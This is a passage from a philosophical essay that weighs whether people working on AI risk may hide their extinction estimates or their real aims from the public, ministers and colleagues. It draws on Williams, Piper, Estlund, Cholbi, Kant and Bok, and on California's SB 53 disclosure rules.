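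Williams's remark about the elite is an argument against the arrangement, because the governor's case for secrecy depends on his being wise and impartial, and nobody outside the residence can check whether he is. Otherwise Williams mostly describes the arrangement, which might not persuade someone who doesn't already dislike it.

Ruth comes close to this picture. She and her colleagues might compare their estimates over lunch and then talk to reporters only about safety procedures. The public can't tell whether she keeps quiet because she fears a reckless rival or because she likes her salary. Owen's colleagues, though, are insiders who know as much about AI as he does, so he would have trouble explaining why they can't be trusted with his reasons.

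### Forgetting on purpose

Later utilitarians mostly moved Sidgwick's division inside each person. The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare thought we should usually follow simple principles that we learned as children and would break only with "the greatest repugnance". He thought we should calculate consequences only in quieter moments, because under pressure we would make mistakes, particularly in our own favour. On this account there is no governing class, because each person both calculates and follows the principles, at different times.

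Williams thought this was no better. A theorist looking at loyalty from the outside sees a device for producing happiness. But a loyal person cares about her friend, and her loyalty produces happiness only if she doesn't think of it as a device. So a woman who works out on Sunday what loyalty is good for must put that out of her mind before she sees her friend on Monday. Williams says she needs "some kind of willed forgetting", which would keep her theory apart from her everyday loyalty, as class barriers kept the theory from ordinary people in Sidgwick's account.

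He also denies that she leaves her ordinary self behind on Sunday. Sidgwick had written that one person's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe. In *The point of view of the universe* (2009), an essay on Sidgwick reprinted after Williams's death, Williams argues that nobody can look at all her own attitudes from such a place, because she reflects as a particular person and relies on those attitudes while she does it.

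This seems too strong as a claim about everyone. A nurse can know that kindness helps patients recover and still be kind because she likes them. The trouble starts when she might calculate that she should stop being kind.

Ruth has that trouble, because she thinks of herself as an honest friend but has decided to be honest only where it doesn't endanger the company. Suppose a friend who has just had a baby asks whether she ever worries about AI. Ruth can remember the 20% and feel like a fraud, or she can avoid thinking about it and say something cheerful. Avoiding it is more comfortable, but after a few years she may no longer be sure what she believes. The company will then have lost someone who might have noticed that the danger was growing.

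### Advice from someone with a plan

In *Utility, Publicity and Manipulation*, the philosopher Adrian Piper (1978) imagines a utilitarian who tells only her closest friends what she believes. They now know that she does everything, including confiding in them, because she thinks it will do the most good. They also can't trust her advice, because she will advise a friend to do one thing if she thinks that is the best way to get him to do another. Piper concludes that a utilitarian does better to hide her convictions even from her friends.

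Piper borrows a distinction between calculating and manipulating. A person calculates when she controls her feelings and behaviour to get a result, and manipulates when she gets it by bypassing somebody else's reason or moral judgment. A therapist calculates what to say to a patient, but she doesn't have to manipulate him because she can help him through his own reasoning. Piper thinks a secret utilitarian does have to manipulate people, because those around her haven't agreed to her goal. Someone who wants to learn to ride a horse can forget about that goal when she chooses a film, but the utilitarian can never set hers aside, since almost anything one does with other people affects somebody's happiness.

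This is harsh on utilitarians, many of whom seem to have good friends. But it describes Ruth quite well when she chooses what to tell reporters. She picks true statements that will keep the public from thinking about whether her company should exist.

Ruth has less excuse than Piper's utilitarian, because she is open about her goal, human survival, and almost everybody shares it. The public lacks only her estimate. If she shared it, people could use their own judgment to pursue that goal, as the therapist's patient does.

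Owen's case is worse. Piper allows that people can be calculating without manipulating one another in business and other joint enterprises, where they have openly agreed on the goal. Nobody minds if a colleague is especially charming on the day he needs a report, as long as everyone wants the report. Owen's colleagues think they are in such an enterprise, but he hides its real purpose. This turns ordinary management into manipulation, because his praise gets them to work toward a goal they haven't agreed to.

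Piper compares the secret utilitarian to a parent. Parents simplify, leave things out and arrange what their children see, and we think this is right because the children will grow up and can then judge what their parents did. The utilitarian can't expect to be judged in this way, because telling other people the truth would undo the good that secrecy does. Owen's colleagues will learn the truth when the regulator acts, so he can ask himself whether they will thank him. Ruth may hope to explain herself once the danger has passed, but she estimates a 20% chance that nobody will be left to hear her.

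### Could utilitarian colleagues trust each other?

Peter Singer thought trust would recover once nearly everyone was a utilitarian. Piper had already disputed this in 1978, when she defended an argument by D. H. Hodgson that Singer had criticized in an earlier article.

Suppose two utilitarians agree to play tennis at noon. Each will go to the court only if that does more good than anything else, which depends on whether the other will be there. Their agreement doesn't help, because each would keep it only if that did the most good, which it would only if the other expected them to. Both know this, so neither has a reason to expect the other to come or to stay away. Hodgson concluded that promises, and truthful statements too, would be worthless among people who all knew one another to be utilitarians.

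Singer replied that telling the truth usually does have the best consequences, because people rely on it. Piper answered that people rely on it only because they already live among truth-tellers, whereas Hodgson was asking how the practice could begin. Allan Gibbard and David Lewis suggested that a record of kept agreements would be a sufficient basis for trust. Piper thought this also assumed what they needed to show.

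Even if Piper is right about a society that starts from nothing, no such society exists. Owen and his colleagues grew up keeping promises, and a record of kept promises is a good reason to expect someone to keep the next one. But Piper's argument does show that if Owen's colleagues know he would break his word whenever enough was at stake, his record on small matters is little evidence of what he would do on large ones. People who think human extinction is at stake may often decide that the stakes are high enough to break a promise.

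### "What makes you boss?"

Williams doubted that an elite would be wise enough to be trusted with secrets. David Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, argues that it wouldn't have the right to rule even if it were wise enough. He accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this gives them authority, which he defines as the moral power to require or forbid things by command. His reply to anyone who thinks it does is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?", and he calls their mistake the expert/boss fallacy.

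A doctor's expertise is a good reason to follow her advice, but Estlund says that her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. He then asks us to suppose that one religion is true and that its followers know how a country should be run. Anyone who thinks that the people who know should rule would have to let those followers rule him, even if he belongs to a different religion. Estlund thinks the followers' knowledge can't justify their power over people who can reasonably doubt that they have that knowledge.

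Estlund excludes the doubts of people who are crazy or vicious, such as a racist who thinks his own race should rule the others. But a doubt doesn't have to be correct to count. Plenty of well-informed people think that 20% is far too high. They may all be wrong, but they aren't crazy or vicious, so Ruth can't dismiss their disagreement.

Bryan Caplan, who accused Singer of a noble lie, had earlier debated Estlund in Cato Unbound (2006) about whether to give economists more say in government, as Caplan wanted. In *The Expert/Boss Fallacy*, Estlund replied that reasonable citizens could doubt that economists know best, even if he and Caplan didn't. In *On Bosses*, he granted that a majority bosses people as much as a panel of economists would, and that some bosses are legitimate, but he said "because I know best" was not a good enough reason to boss people. Caplan answered in *The Circularity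 of General Acceptability?* that it seemed a much better reason than "because there are more of us".

Estlund thinks democratic laws bind us because open debate and voting tend to produce better decisions than chance does, and because people who disagree about who the experts are can still accept them as a way of deciding. He doesn't rely on numbers, which Caplan is right to say aren't much of a reason on their own, or on fairness, since a coin toss is fair and nobody wants to be governed by one. *Authority and Expertise*, a paper that discusses Estlund's critics, offers another reason. Expert orders are useful only to people who can identify the expert more easily than they can judge the question themselves. In a country where people have many different outlooks, citizens either can't do this or would pick different experts.

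Ruth could say that none of this concerns her, because she gives no orders. Estlund says in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that knowing better can't justify coercing someone to obey, and Ruth isn't coercing anybody. The adviser who talked to the minister about fraud could say the same, because the minister is the boss and she only decided what he would hear.

But what the minister hears affects how much respect his decisions deserve. Estlund compares a law to a jury's verdict. A jailer who thinks the jury was wrong still mustn't free the prisoner, partly because trials, with their evidence and cross-examination, are fairly good at finding out who is guilty. Suppose a fingerprint expert thinks there is a one in five chance that the prints belong to someone else, and tells the jury only that her laboratory follows careful procedures. She hasn't made herself the judge, but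 the verdict deserves less respect than it otherwise would, and neither the jury nor the prisoner knows it. The adviser reduced the respect that the minister's testing law deserves in the same way.

Ruth also works for a company that exposes people to a risk without asking them. Estlund rejects John Locke's idea that people consent to a government merely by enjoying its benefits, because nobody can consent to something without realising it. By the same reasoning, a man who uses the company's chatbot to write letters hasn't agreed to a 20% chance that its successors will kill him. Even a patient's signed consent form would be invalid if the surgeon had hidden a risk that large.

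### People who can't weigh what they carry

In *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality* (2020), Michael Cholbi notes that critics of esoteric morality rarely explain what is wrong with it. He begins by rejecting several common explanations. Kurt Baier, whom Eggleston quotes, had called esoteric morality a contradiction in terms, but Cholbi agrees with its defenders that a definition can't settle the matter. Another complaint is that it's unfair to judge people by a standard hidden from them. Defenders can answer that they needn't blame anyone for following the ordinary rules, since they want people to follow those rules. The Victorian philosopher W. K. Clifford thought it was always wrong to push away evidence against one's beliefs. Cholbi replies that there can be good moral reasons to leave evidence alone, including reasons of privacy that don't depend on consequentialism.

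His own argument is about who carries the burdens. When people live by a moral theory, some end up better off and others worse off. The theory therefore implies that each person's share of benefits and burdens is justified, and if any share is not, the theory is at least partly false. To find out, the theorist needs to know how heavy each burden is, and the person carrying it has the best evidence of that.

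Cholbi gives two reasons for this. First, how bad a burden is depends partly on how it feels, so two people with equally few friends may not be equally badly off. Second, people cannot fully judge some experiences without having had them. L. A. Paul argues that a childless person cannot learn what being a parent is like by talking to parents, and Cholbi thinks the same is true of watching a friend die in battle or settling in a foreign country.

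He allows that people can be wrong about their own burdens. Dickens's Scrooge thinks ordinary decency is too much to ask of him and can't see what he demands of his clerk, Bob Cratchit. But to show that Scrooge is wrong, we have to give reasons against what he says, so we have to listen to him first.

So far, a secretive theorist could ask everyone about their burdens and adjust her theory without telling them what it was. Cholbi replies that discovering a burden is too heavy doesn't show which part of the theory is wrong. The theory may be mistaken about what is good for people, or it may be wrong to demand that everyone do the most good rather than enough. The people who bear the burdens will have opinions about this too, and they might accept a heavy burden for the sake of a theory they admired. Cholbi thinks that a theorist who needs their judgment about burdens has no good reason to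 ignore it about everything else. She therefore has to show them the whole theory, which means she can't keep it secret.

This last step is the weakest. Cholbi admits that people have no special authority on the rest of the theory. A doctor asks a patient where it hurts because only the patient knows, but she doesn't have to ask him what is causing the pain. The theorist could treat people's reports of their burdens in the same way, but she would still have to collect those reports, and Ruth has not done so.

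One objection to Cholbi's view is that if every theory needs the agreement of the people who live by it, no theory is ever finally established. He accepts this, and thinks it sensible given how much people disagree about morality. Another objection is that his view gives ignorant people too much power over morality, whereas Sidgwick wanted people of exceptional intellect and character to look after it. Cholbi replies that even exceptional people need evidence that only the others have. He adds that a discussion can have rules, like those the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas proposed, that let everyone speak but make the outcome depend only on the better arguments.

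Consequentialists may also suspect that Cholbi assumes they are wrong when he requires them to justify their theory to each person. He replies that his requirement concerns evidence rather than respect, and that people might still choose consequentialism after discussing everything openly. This is a good reply about the burdens, because consequentialists also need to know how much people suffer.

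Eggleston's objection is the most relevant to AI. Nearly every moral theory, he argues, tells people to prevent disasters, and they might be able to prevent some disaster only if some of them stop thinking in terms of the theory. So nearly every theory could require some secrecy. Cholbi answers that people who all accepted a theory could agree together that some of them should set it aside, as a constitution may let a president suspend parts of it in an emergency. But that answer covers only emergencies people have been able to discuss. An AI insider who thinks she is in an emergency can't use it, because the public hasn't agreed that she may hide the danger from them.

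The sound part of Cholbi's argument applies directly to Ruth, even though she has no secret moral theory, because she hides the burden itself. Suppose the company's AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone and an 80% chance of curing enough diseases to give everyone 10 more years of life. If the company goes ahead, a woman with one year left can expect 0.8 × 11 = 8.8 years instead of one, while her granddaughter can expect 0.8 × 85 = 68 years instead of 75.

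Ruth could work this out from life-expectancy tables without talking to anyone. But only the grandmother knows whether she would accept that loss to the child in return for nearly eight more years for herself, and Ruth can't ask her without mentioning the 20%. The grandmother knows what she would be risking, even though nobody has experienced extinction and so nobody can describe it as a parent can describe parenthood.

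Owen's colleagues carry a smaller burden. They are giving two years to the project and may lose their bonuses or their jobs if the regulator blocks the release. Some might be delighted to help stop it, while others might have refused to join. Owen has guessed how each of them would feel instead of finding out.

### Usually wrong, but not always

Consequentialists generally reply that elitism, paternalism, deception and manipulation are usually wrong because they usually do harm. They deny that these things are always wrong, and say that a critic who insists they are has assumed that consequentialism is false. The philosopher Peter Railton similarly objected to requiring that a moral theory be public, arguing that this would exempt one kind of act, the teaching of a moral theory, from being judged by its consequences.

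This succeeds as a defence of the theory. Williams, Piper and Estlund don't show that a secret could never do enough good to be right, and someone who already believes that only consequences matter has no reason to change his mind. But it is a much weaker defence of Ruth. It implies that most people who deceive the public for its own good are wrong to do so, and leaves her to decide whether she is an exception. Hare thought that people calculating under pressure tend to favour themselves, and this applies directly to Ruth, who is deciding whether to keep a well-paid job by saying nothing.

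Another reply is that the people who know the secret needn't be a social class. On de Lazari-Radek and Singer's view, anyone might have a reason to keep a secret, including a villager like Tom with his aunt's tomb. This removes much of the force of the "Government House" objection, because Tom doesn't govern anyone.

But many of the people who privately put the risk of extinction at 20% and keep quiet about it work for a few companies and know one another. They aren't scattered through the population like Tom, so the old colonial picture fits them better than its modern replacement. The fit is imperfect because some insiders have published their estimates. Paul Christiano gave his publicly, and campaigners put them on a truck where passers-by could read them.

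Elitism is also a slightly unfair word for what the adviser did, because she thought the minister was busy and had heard a lot of nonsense about robots, not that he was stupid. He could have overcome both obstacles in an afternoon if she had given him the chance. She was still being paternalistic, because she decided what it would be good for him to know.

### A governor without soldiers

A colonial governor could enforce his rules, and he could usually sail home if they failed. Insiders mostly can't do either. Ruth can't make anyone do anything, and if AI kills everyone, she will die too. For both reasons, the objection is weaker against her than against the elite Williams had in mind.

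But sharing the risk doesn't give her the right to choose it for others. If a ship's captain knows that the hull may fail and puts to sea without telling the passengers, he wrongs them even though he would drown with them. Ruth also stands to gain more than other people. If the company succeeds, she may own valuable shares on top of the ten extra years that she, the grandmother and everybody else will get.

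Ruth's lack of power matters more. The public can read other people's estimates, and can ask its government to stop the company whatever she says. If she is one junior researcher among thousands, her silence changes very little. But the company is exposing people to the risk without having to command them, and its silence consists of her silence and her colleagues'. The objection applies almost fully to the chief executive, who is much more like the governor because he decides whether to build the next model and may have seen all the staff's estimates.

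In one respect the objection is stronger against all of them than against Sidgwick's secret rule-breaker. Tom's village loses nothing if it never learns about the tomb, and his secrecy protects it. Ruth's secrecy leaves the public facing the same 20% risk, unless her silence really does keep a worse company from taking over. The public also can't try to reduce a risk it hasn't heard of.

Insiders sometimes hide things from people more powerful than they are. Williams's complaint is about rulers who hide their reasons from the people they rule, so it would hardly apply if Owen had hidden his plan only from the executives, who could have cancelled the project and fired him. Estlund's question would favour Owen too, since Owen wants to give the decision to a regulator with the legal authority to make it. But he also hid the plan from three colleagues who had no power over him and would share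 the blame. He could have told them the truth before they joined, and the worst they could have done was refuse or tell the executives.

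## Ask whether the concealment could be defended openly

Owen hid his plan from his three colleagues because he wasn't sure they would help if they knew about it. Kant would have counted that against the plan. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he proposed a test for any action that affects other people's rights. Such an action is wrong if announcing its maxim, the principle the person is acting on, would defeat the person's purpose or be bound to make everyone oppose the action.

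### Plans that only work in secret

Kant imagines a state that has promised to help an ally and now finds the promise dangerous. Its ruler says he gave his word as a sovereign, who answers to nobody, but is breaking it as an official, who answers to the state. Kant replies that if a ruler published this principle, other states would avoid alliances with him. The adviser who talked to the minister about fraud has a similar excuse. She owes him her opinion as an adviser, but thinks she may withhold it as a human being who wants the species to survive. No minister who knew she reasoned this way would rely on her.

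Kant says that passing the test proves little, because a ruler with overwhelming power can announce an unjust plan and nobody can stop him. Similarly, the head of a rich AI company can say in public that his next model might kill everyone and that he will build it anyway. He would not be concealing the risk, but he might still have no right to build the model.

Some good plans seem to fail this test. Kant concluded that rebellion against a tyrant is always wrong, because rebels can't announce it in advance, whereas the tyrant can safely announce that he will execute them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) objects that this result depends on who has the power, and that by the same logic a stronger despot could pass the test with more of his maxims. It also gives the example of police who can't publish the date of a planned raid on the local mafia, which doesn't make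 the raid unjust.

The police can solve their problem by stating the maxim more generally. They can announce that they raid suspected criminals without warning, and the raids will still work. But the adviser can do the same by replacing "I don't mention extinction to ministers who would think me a crank", which she couldn't announce, with "I use my judgement about what to raise", which she could. Nobody has settled how general a maxim should be, so people can often pass Kant's test by being vague.

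The encyclopedia discusses David Luban's suggestion for repairing the test. If publicity would defeat a plan, this counts against the plan only if the people who would defeat it have at least partly good moral reasons. Criminals have no good reason to dodge a lawful raid, so unannounced police raids pass. The same idea helps with vagueness, because a maxim should be specific enough for the people it affects to see what they might object to. It is enough for suspects to know that raids come without warning. But "advisers use their judgement" is too vague, because a minister who hears it doesn't learn that advisers might leave out a warning about the end of the world.

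### Three demands on a moral theory

The philosopher John Rawls made a related requirement, the publicity condition, famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing the principles of justice for their society, and supposed that everyone would know these principles as well as if they had all agreed on them. People should therefore choose principles that would still work, and help keep society stable, when everybody knew that everybody accepted them.

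Philosophers also apply conditions of this kind to whole moral theories, and Eggleston distinguishes three. The weakest is that a theory must never require everyone to reject it. A stronger one is that it must never require anyone to reject it. The strongest, from Rawls, is that everyone must be able to accept the theory and acknowledge it openly to one another.

Suppose every villager thinks he should secretly leave food for a poor widow, and each keeps doing so only because he believes nobody else does. The principle meets the first two demands because nobody has to reject it. But if the villagers discussed it, each would leave the job to the others and the widow would go hungry, so the principle fails Rawls's condition. Sidgwick's morality already fails the second demand, because it requires most people to reject the idea that secrecy can make an act right. A theory on which everyone,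 including its supporters, should believe something else would fail all three.

Eggleston rejects even the weakest demand, for two reasons. The first is that it begs the question against consequentialists. People can't simply decide to stop believing a theory, so a theory can require everyone to reject it only by requiring somebody to do things that would change people's minds, such as rewriting what schools teach. Forbidding such theories therefore means saying that those acts are always wrong, which consequentialists deny. Rawls said only that publicity seemed a reasonable condition, not that it was part of the meaning of morality. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler replied that a consequentialist can just say it doesn't seem reasonable to him.

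This is a good reply to anyone who treats publicity as a neutral test that every moral theory must pass. But a critic can also give moral reasons for requiring publicity, and Eggleston grants that such reasons count if they belong to a rival theory. Kantians, for example, say that you couldn't justify deceiving someone about morality to her face, and that she needs the truth to run her own life. Eggleston answers that even Kantians may have to make exceptions, and that few people would accept a Kantian theory without any. He may be right, but the adviser still has to say what she would tell the minister to his face.

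Eggleston also considers modern republicans such as Philip Pettit, who think people are unfree whenever someone has power over them and isn't forced to use it in their interests. Even a slave with a kind master is unfree. That looks like a strong objection to a secretive elite. Eggleston replies that secrecy might sometimes serve people's common interests, in which case it wouldn't violate their freedom. But Pettit wants rulers to be *forced* to serve those interests, and people can hardly force anyone to change a policy they don't know about. Eggleston's better point is that Pettit would tolerate some domination if the result was less domination overall.

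Eggleston's second reason is that the condition is too demanding. This reason rests on the argument about disasters that Cholbi tried to answer. Suppose a terrorist will destroy a city unless a broadcaster shows a film so persuasive that everyone who sees it gives up their moral theory. Even a very modest theory, which only requires people to prevent disasters when doing so takes little sacrifice, would require her to show the film and so wipe out belief in the theory. Kant's theory can have the same problem, since someone might be able to avoid telling a lie only by doing something that made everybody abandon the theory. A theory is safe from such cases only if it requires people to preserve belief in it above everything else, including human lives, and nobody should want a theory like that.

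The argument is sound, but it depends on very strange cases. Eggleston says they are unlikely to arise and that he needs them only to be possible. He grants that someone might formulate a useful version of the condition for the actual world, which would compare theories by how much secrecy they need, given what people are like. He also quotes the philosopher David Brink, who thinks a theory would be less plausible if it required secrecy in the actual world. The adviser wants secrecy in the actual world, and her case involves no threat to blow up a city, so Eggleston's second refutation doesn't help her much.

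### Rules that everyone could know

Brad Hooker defends rule-consequentialism, the view that acts are wrong if they break rules chosen for their good consequences. In *Publicity in morality*, he replies to de Lazari-Radek and Singer's defence of secrecy. He thinks moral rules must be suitable for everyone to know, for parents and teachers to teach, and for people to cite when they justify themselves to others.

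Hooker points out an odd consequence of judging everything directly by its results. Blaming and punishing are acts too, so it could be right to blame and even imprison somebody for doing the right thing. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think the surgeon who secretly killed a patient for his organs acted rightly, but if the police caught her, it might still be right to send her to prison, to reassure everyone else who needs an operation. On Hooker's approach she would have done wrong, because hardly anybody would go to a hospital if the public rules allowed such killings.

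De Lazari-Radek and Singer concede that people should make decisions by rules and that a public morality should consist of rules. Hooker (2016) goes further in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*, arguing that if nobody should be blamed for following the best such rules, there are strong reasons to think that the same rules settle what is wrong. A consequentialist can resist by separating wrongness from blame. We don't blame a careful driver who hits a child who ran into the road, even though the outcome is bad. Still, most of us think the surgeon should feel guilty, and it is hard to see what she should feel guilty about if her act was right.

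Hooker's opponents answer, in a footnote of Eggleston's paper, that his rules tell people to prevent disasters, so he too would have to allow secrecy if a disaster could not be prevented without it. This matters for AI because insiders who hide their fears often think they are preventing the worst disaster of all.

But suppose such an exception were a public rule, so that everybody knew advisers may mislead ministers whenever they think a disaster is near. A minister would have to wonder whether a warning was exaggerated, and whether the absence of one meant that his adviser was hiding something. He would be least able to trust advice when he most needed it. Advisers with a strict public duty to be candid would probably prevent more disasters.

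Some officials are open about their policies but hide the moral theory behind them. In *Government House Moral Theory* (2021), a chapter of his book *Secret Government*, Brian Kogelmann considers a utilitarian who recommends policies as if she believed in a different theory. He thinks people who demand publicity have given little argument for forbidding this, so he looks for one in the work of Bernard Williams. None of the arguments he finds there rules out secret reasons, and he concludes that the ban has no compelling justification. He also thinks politics would often work better with less publicity, according to a review of the book from the Independent Institute.

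Kogelmann's conclusion helps some officials but not the adviser. Suppose a minister wants free school meals because he has calculated that they would maximise happiness, but tells parliament that no child should go hungry. Members of parliament can judge the meals, the cost and the argument about hungry children without knowing his private theory. But they couldn't judge a danger he had never mentioned. And if his theory allowed him to mislead them about facts, they would need to know the theory before they could trust his figures.

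### Secrets that people know about

We can therefore accept some secrecy without accepting all of it, and a distinction made by the American political theorist Dennis Thompson helps to decide which. Voters have to know what officials do in order to judge them, but officials sometimes can't do what voters want if everyone knows the details. According to *People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, Thompson gives two arguments for secrecy. One is that it may be necessary. The other is what he calls second-order publicity about first-order secrecy, which means officials may hide a particular matter if they don't hide the rule that allows it. People can then argue about the rule and change it.

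Patients in drug trials accept a similar kind of concealment. They know that some of them will get a placebo and that nobody will tell them which, and they sign up anyway because they understand why. Drivers also know that some police cars are unmarked, but not which ones.

Appeals to necessity without a public rule have a worse record. Polish leaders secretly helped the United States with its extraordinary rendition programme, in which American agents moved terrorism suspects between countries outside the normal legal process. According to a post on the Blog of the APA (2026), they saw the American alliance as protection against Russia and judged their part in the programme necessary for security. They may have been sincere, but Polish citizens didn't know about the policy, so they couldn't challenge it or vote against the people responsible.

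Sissela Bok's *Lying* (1978) sets a stricter test. Bok, a moral philosopher, argues that liars should consider the lie from the deceived person's position and be able to justify it to reasonable people in general. Consulting their own conscience is only a start, because people are generous to themselves, and consulting friends is better, though friends tend to share the liar's assumptions. In politics, Bok would permit only deceptive practices that people could openly debate and consent to in advance. She wouldn't leave the decision to the adviser's friends in AI safety, because the adviser could easily get them to agree that the minister isn't ready for the truth.

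A scientist who withholds the recipe for a dangerous virus, and says so, passes these tests easily. Her readers can complain if they think she leaves out too much, and anyone who hoped to misuse the recipe has only bad reasons for objecting.

Now suppose an AI laboratory announces that it never tells the public how likely its products are to kill everyone, because the truth would cause panic. Most people would conclude that the figure was alarming and demand to see it, so the announcement would defeat its purpose. They would also have an excellent reason to demand it, because they can't judge a rule about hiding the danger without knowing roughly how great the danger is. A rule about virus recipes is different, since people can judge it without reading a recipe. They might not mind the laboratory's secrecy if it privately thought the chance was one in a billion, but they certainly would if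 it thought the chance was one in five.

Some concealment can be defended openly. A regulator who thinks a bank has a 20% chance of failing may keep quiet, because savers who heard the figure might rush to withdraw their money and bring the bank down. Many savers would accept that rule in advance, because in many countries the state insures their deposits and the regulator who knows the figure can step in. The adviser's case is different because nobody insures the public against extinction, and she is hiding her estimate from the person who could act on it.

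### California's rule on blacking things out

California has put something like second-order publicity into law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) on 29 September 2025, to take effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new model, summaries of their risk assessments and the results.

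A developer may black out parts of these documents when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version and keep the full text for five years. A reader might therefore learn that a paragraph about biological weapons was removed for public safety, and can at least ask whether that is plausible.

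This rule has a gap, because the developer has to describe the missing passage only as far as the reasons for removing it allow. Sometimes that is sensible. American agencies, for example, occasionally refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists, because admitting it would reveal the secret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a Glomar response and argues that the public could accept it as long as people can discuss the permitted grounds and there are procedures for checking how officials use them.

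The checks on developers are weak. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, lawmakers narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns, removing, among other things, a requirement for independent audits from 2030. A developer therefore decides for itself, at least at first, what it needs to redact. The law firm ZwillGen advises companies to avoid excessive redaction, which could undermine the disclosures. The advice is sound, but a reader who sees only the published version can't tell whether a company has followed it. Trade secrets are also a less persuasive reason to redact than public safety, because they protect the company rather than the reader.

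The law treats lying about the danger much more strictly than hiding a detail. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This could cover misleading emphasis as well as lies. But the legal definition of catastrophic risk covers only particular kinds of incident that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The assessments the law requires are also the company's official ones, so the company doesn't have to publish what Ruth and her colleagues tell each other informally.

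The law also lets some assessments of danger stay confidential. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and the public has no right to see these summaries. But this arrangement has two safeguards that the adviser's concealment lacked: everyone can read the law that set it up, and people with public responsibilities receive the summaries.

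### What the adviser could have said

The adviser's real maxim is that advisers may hide their worst fear from a minister who would probably laugh at it. It couldn't survive being made public, because ministers want complete advice, which is a good reason to reject the maxim. She might object that the minister is at fault for laughing at a serious argument. That is a fair complaint about him, but his laughter isn't why the maxim would fail.

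Advisers could openly defend a rule of beginning with whatever is easiest to explain, and ministers probably assume they do this already. So an adviser could begin with voice-cloning fraud and lost jobs, and then say something like, "There's a bigger danger that many sensible people don't believe in. I think there is about a one in five chance that AI will kill everyone, and I can give you the names of people who think that's absurd. You should pass the testing law even if you agree with them."

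Her original calculation left out this option. She had assumed that the minister would pass no law if he dismissed her, but he would still have a fraud problem. If she tells him everything, there is, as before, a 10% chance that he passes the stricter law, which cuts the risk of extinction by three percentage points. In the other 90% of cases he thinks she is odd, but there is still some chance, p, that he passes the ordinary testing law because of the fraud, which cuts the risk by one point. The expected cut is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × p, or 0.3 + 0.9p points. Concealment gave 0.5, so telling him everything is better if p is above about 22%. She had put the law's chances at 50% if she kept quiet, so concealment is better only if she thinks that seeming odd would reduce those chances by more than half.

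If she is afraid of looking like the only crank, she could follow Eli Tyre's suggestion that many people speak up together, and ask other advisers to put their estimates in a joint letter. Kant's second principle is that plans that need publicity to work are both just and good politics, because they depend on the public's trust. The letter is such a plan. The principle is too generous, since a cigarette advertisement also needs publicity, but the letter would not depend on keeping the minister ignorant.

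If she still can't face it, she should at least tell him that she is briefing him only on fraud and jobs, and that he should ask someone else about the largest risks. He still wouldn't know her estimate, but he wouldn't think he had heard the worst.

### An advertisement with an expiry date

Ilya Sutskever could have announced in 2016 that OpenAI would share less of its science later, since announcing a plan to stop publishing dangerous results doesn't prevent a laboratory from carrying it out. Using openness to recruit people is harder to defend openly. If recruits were supposed to think that the sharing would last, the plan could work only if they didn't know what his email said.

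The encyclopedia has an example that fits quite well. Suppose the real aim of the courts is to keep the peace, but people accept verdicts more readily if they think the aim is justice. The courts couldn't announce that they only pretend to pursue justice. The encyclopedia suggests that a more general maxim would survive publicity: an institution may let people think it is pursuing one legitimate goal when it is really pursuing another. This seems doubtful, because anybody who knew that institutions did this would start asking what each one was really for. Recruits who are about to spend years on a project have more reason to ask than most people.

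To be honest with applicants, the laboratory could write in its job advertisement, "We publish our research now, and we expect to publish less of it as it becomes more dangerous." OpenAI came close to this in its April 2018 charter, where it wrote that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing in future, and people went on applying. If the advertisement had included the sentence in 2016, some researchers who cared about open science would have gone elsewhere, but they would also have had the most reason to feel cheated later.

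If Sutskever did tell candidates this at their interviews, only readers of the founders' public praise of openness still have a complaint. They gave up less by trusting that praise than someone who took a job did.

### Asking colleagues first

Owen's maxim is that he may lie to colleagues about a project's purpose to recruit them, if the real purpose is good enough. If they knew this, they would want to know the real purpose of everything he asked them to do. If he couldn't trust them with the truth before they joined, he could at least have said that the project had a purpose he wasn't free to explain. Some people would accept a job on those terms. The man who recruited for a secret AI research programme apparently offered roughly those terms, though he should also have said that he didn't know the purpose himself.

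He also hid the plan from the company's executives, and here Kant's original test gives the wrong result. Owen couldn't have told them he was collecting evidence against the next release, because they might have stopped him. By that standard he acted wrongly, like Kant's rebels and nearly every whistleblower. But if the executives wanted to stop him in order to bury evidence of danger, that would be a bad reason, so on Luban's version their opposition doesn't count against him.

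Besides, lawmakers have already announced the rule Owen needs. SB 53 extends whistleblower protections, and according to ZwillGen it requires developers to set up anonymous internal channels for certain employees to report catastrophic risks. The rule works even though executives know their staff may make these reports. If these protections covered Owen, he could have used them without tricking three people into helping.

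The adviser may also have been planning to trade away her colleagues' favourite policy. Negotiators often have to keep their final position secret from the other side, and their own side knows they do this. She could ask her colleagues in advance what she may give up, and agree with them not to report every offer until the talks are over. A trade union does much the same when it sends somebody to bargain over pay. If her colleagues refuse to let her trade the policy, she can argue with them or let someone else negotiate.

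The friends in Washington would have the most to lose by being open. Their maxim is that friends may help one another into policy jobs and play down the friendship if anyone asks. An employer who knew about this maxim would rightly ask every applicant who their friends were, because he wants to know whether a recommendation is independent. The honest course is to mention the friendship when making the recommendation and leave the decision to somebody else.

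Some AI safety insiders fear that an employer will unfairly hold a link to effective altruism against them. They can decline to discuss their friends and affiliations with anyone, just as an agency may refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists. This works only if they also decline when the answer would be harmless, since otherwise refusing gives away the answer. The policy doesn't allow them to recommend a friend as though he were a stranger.

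## Check whether insiders know better and how the public takes the truth

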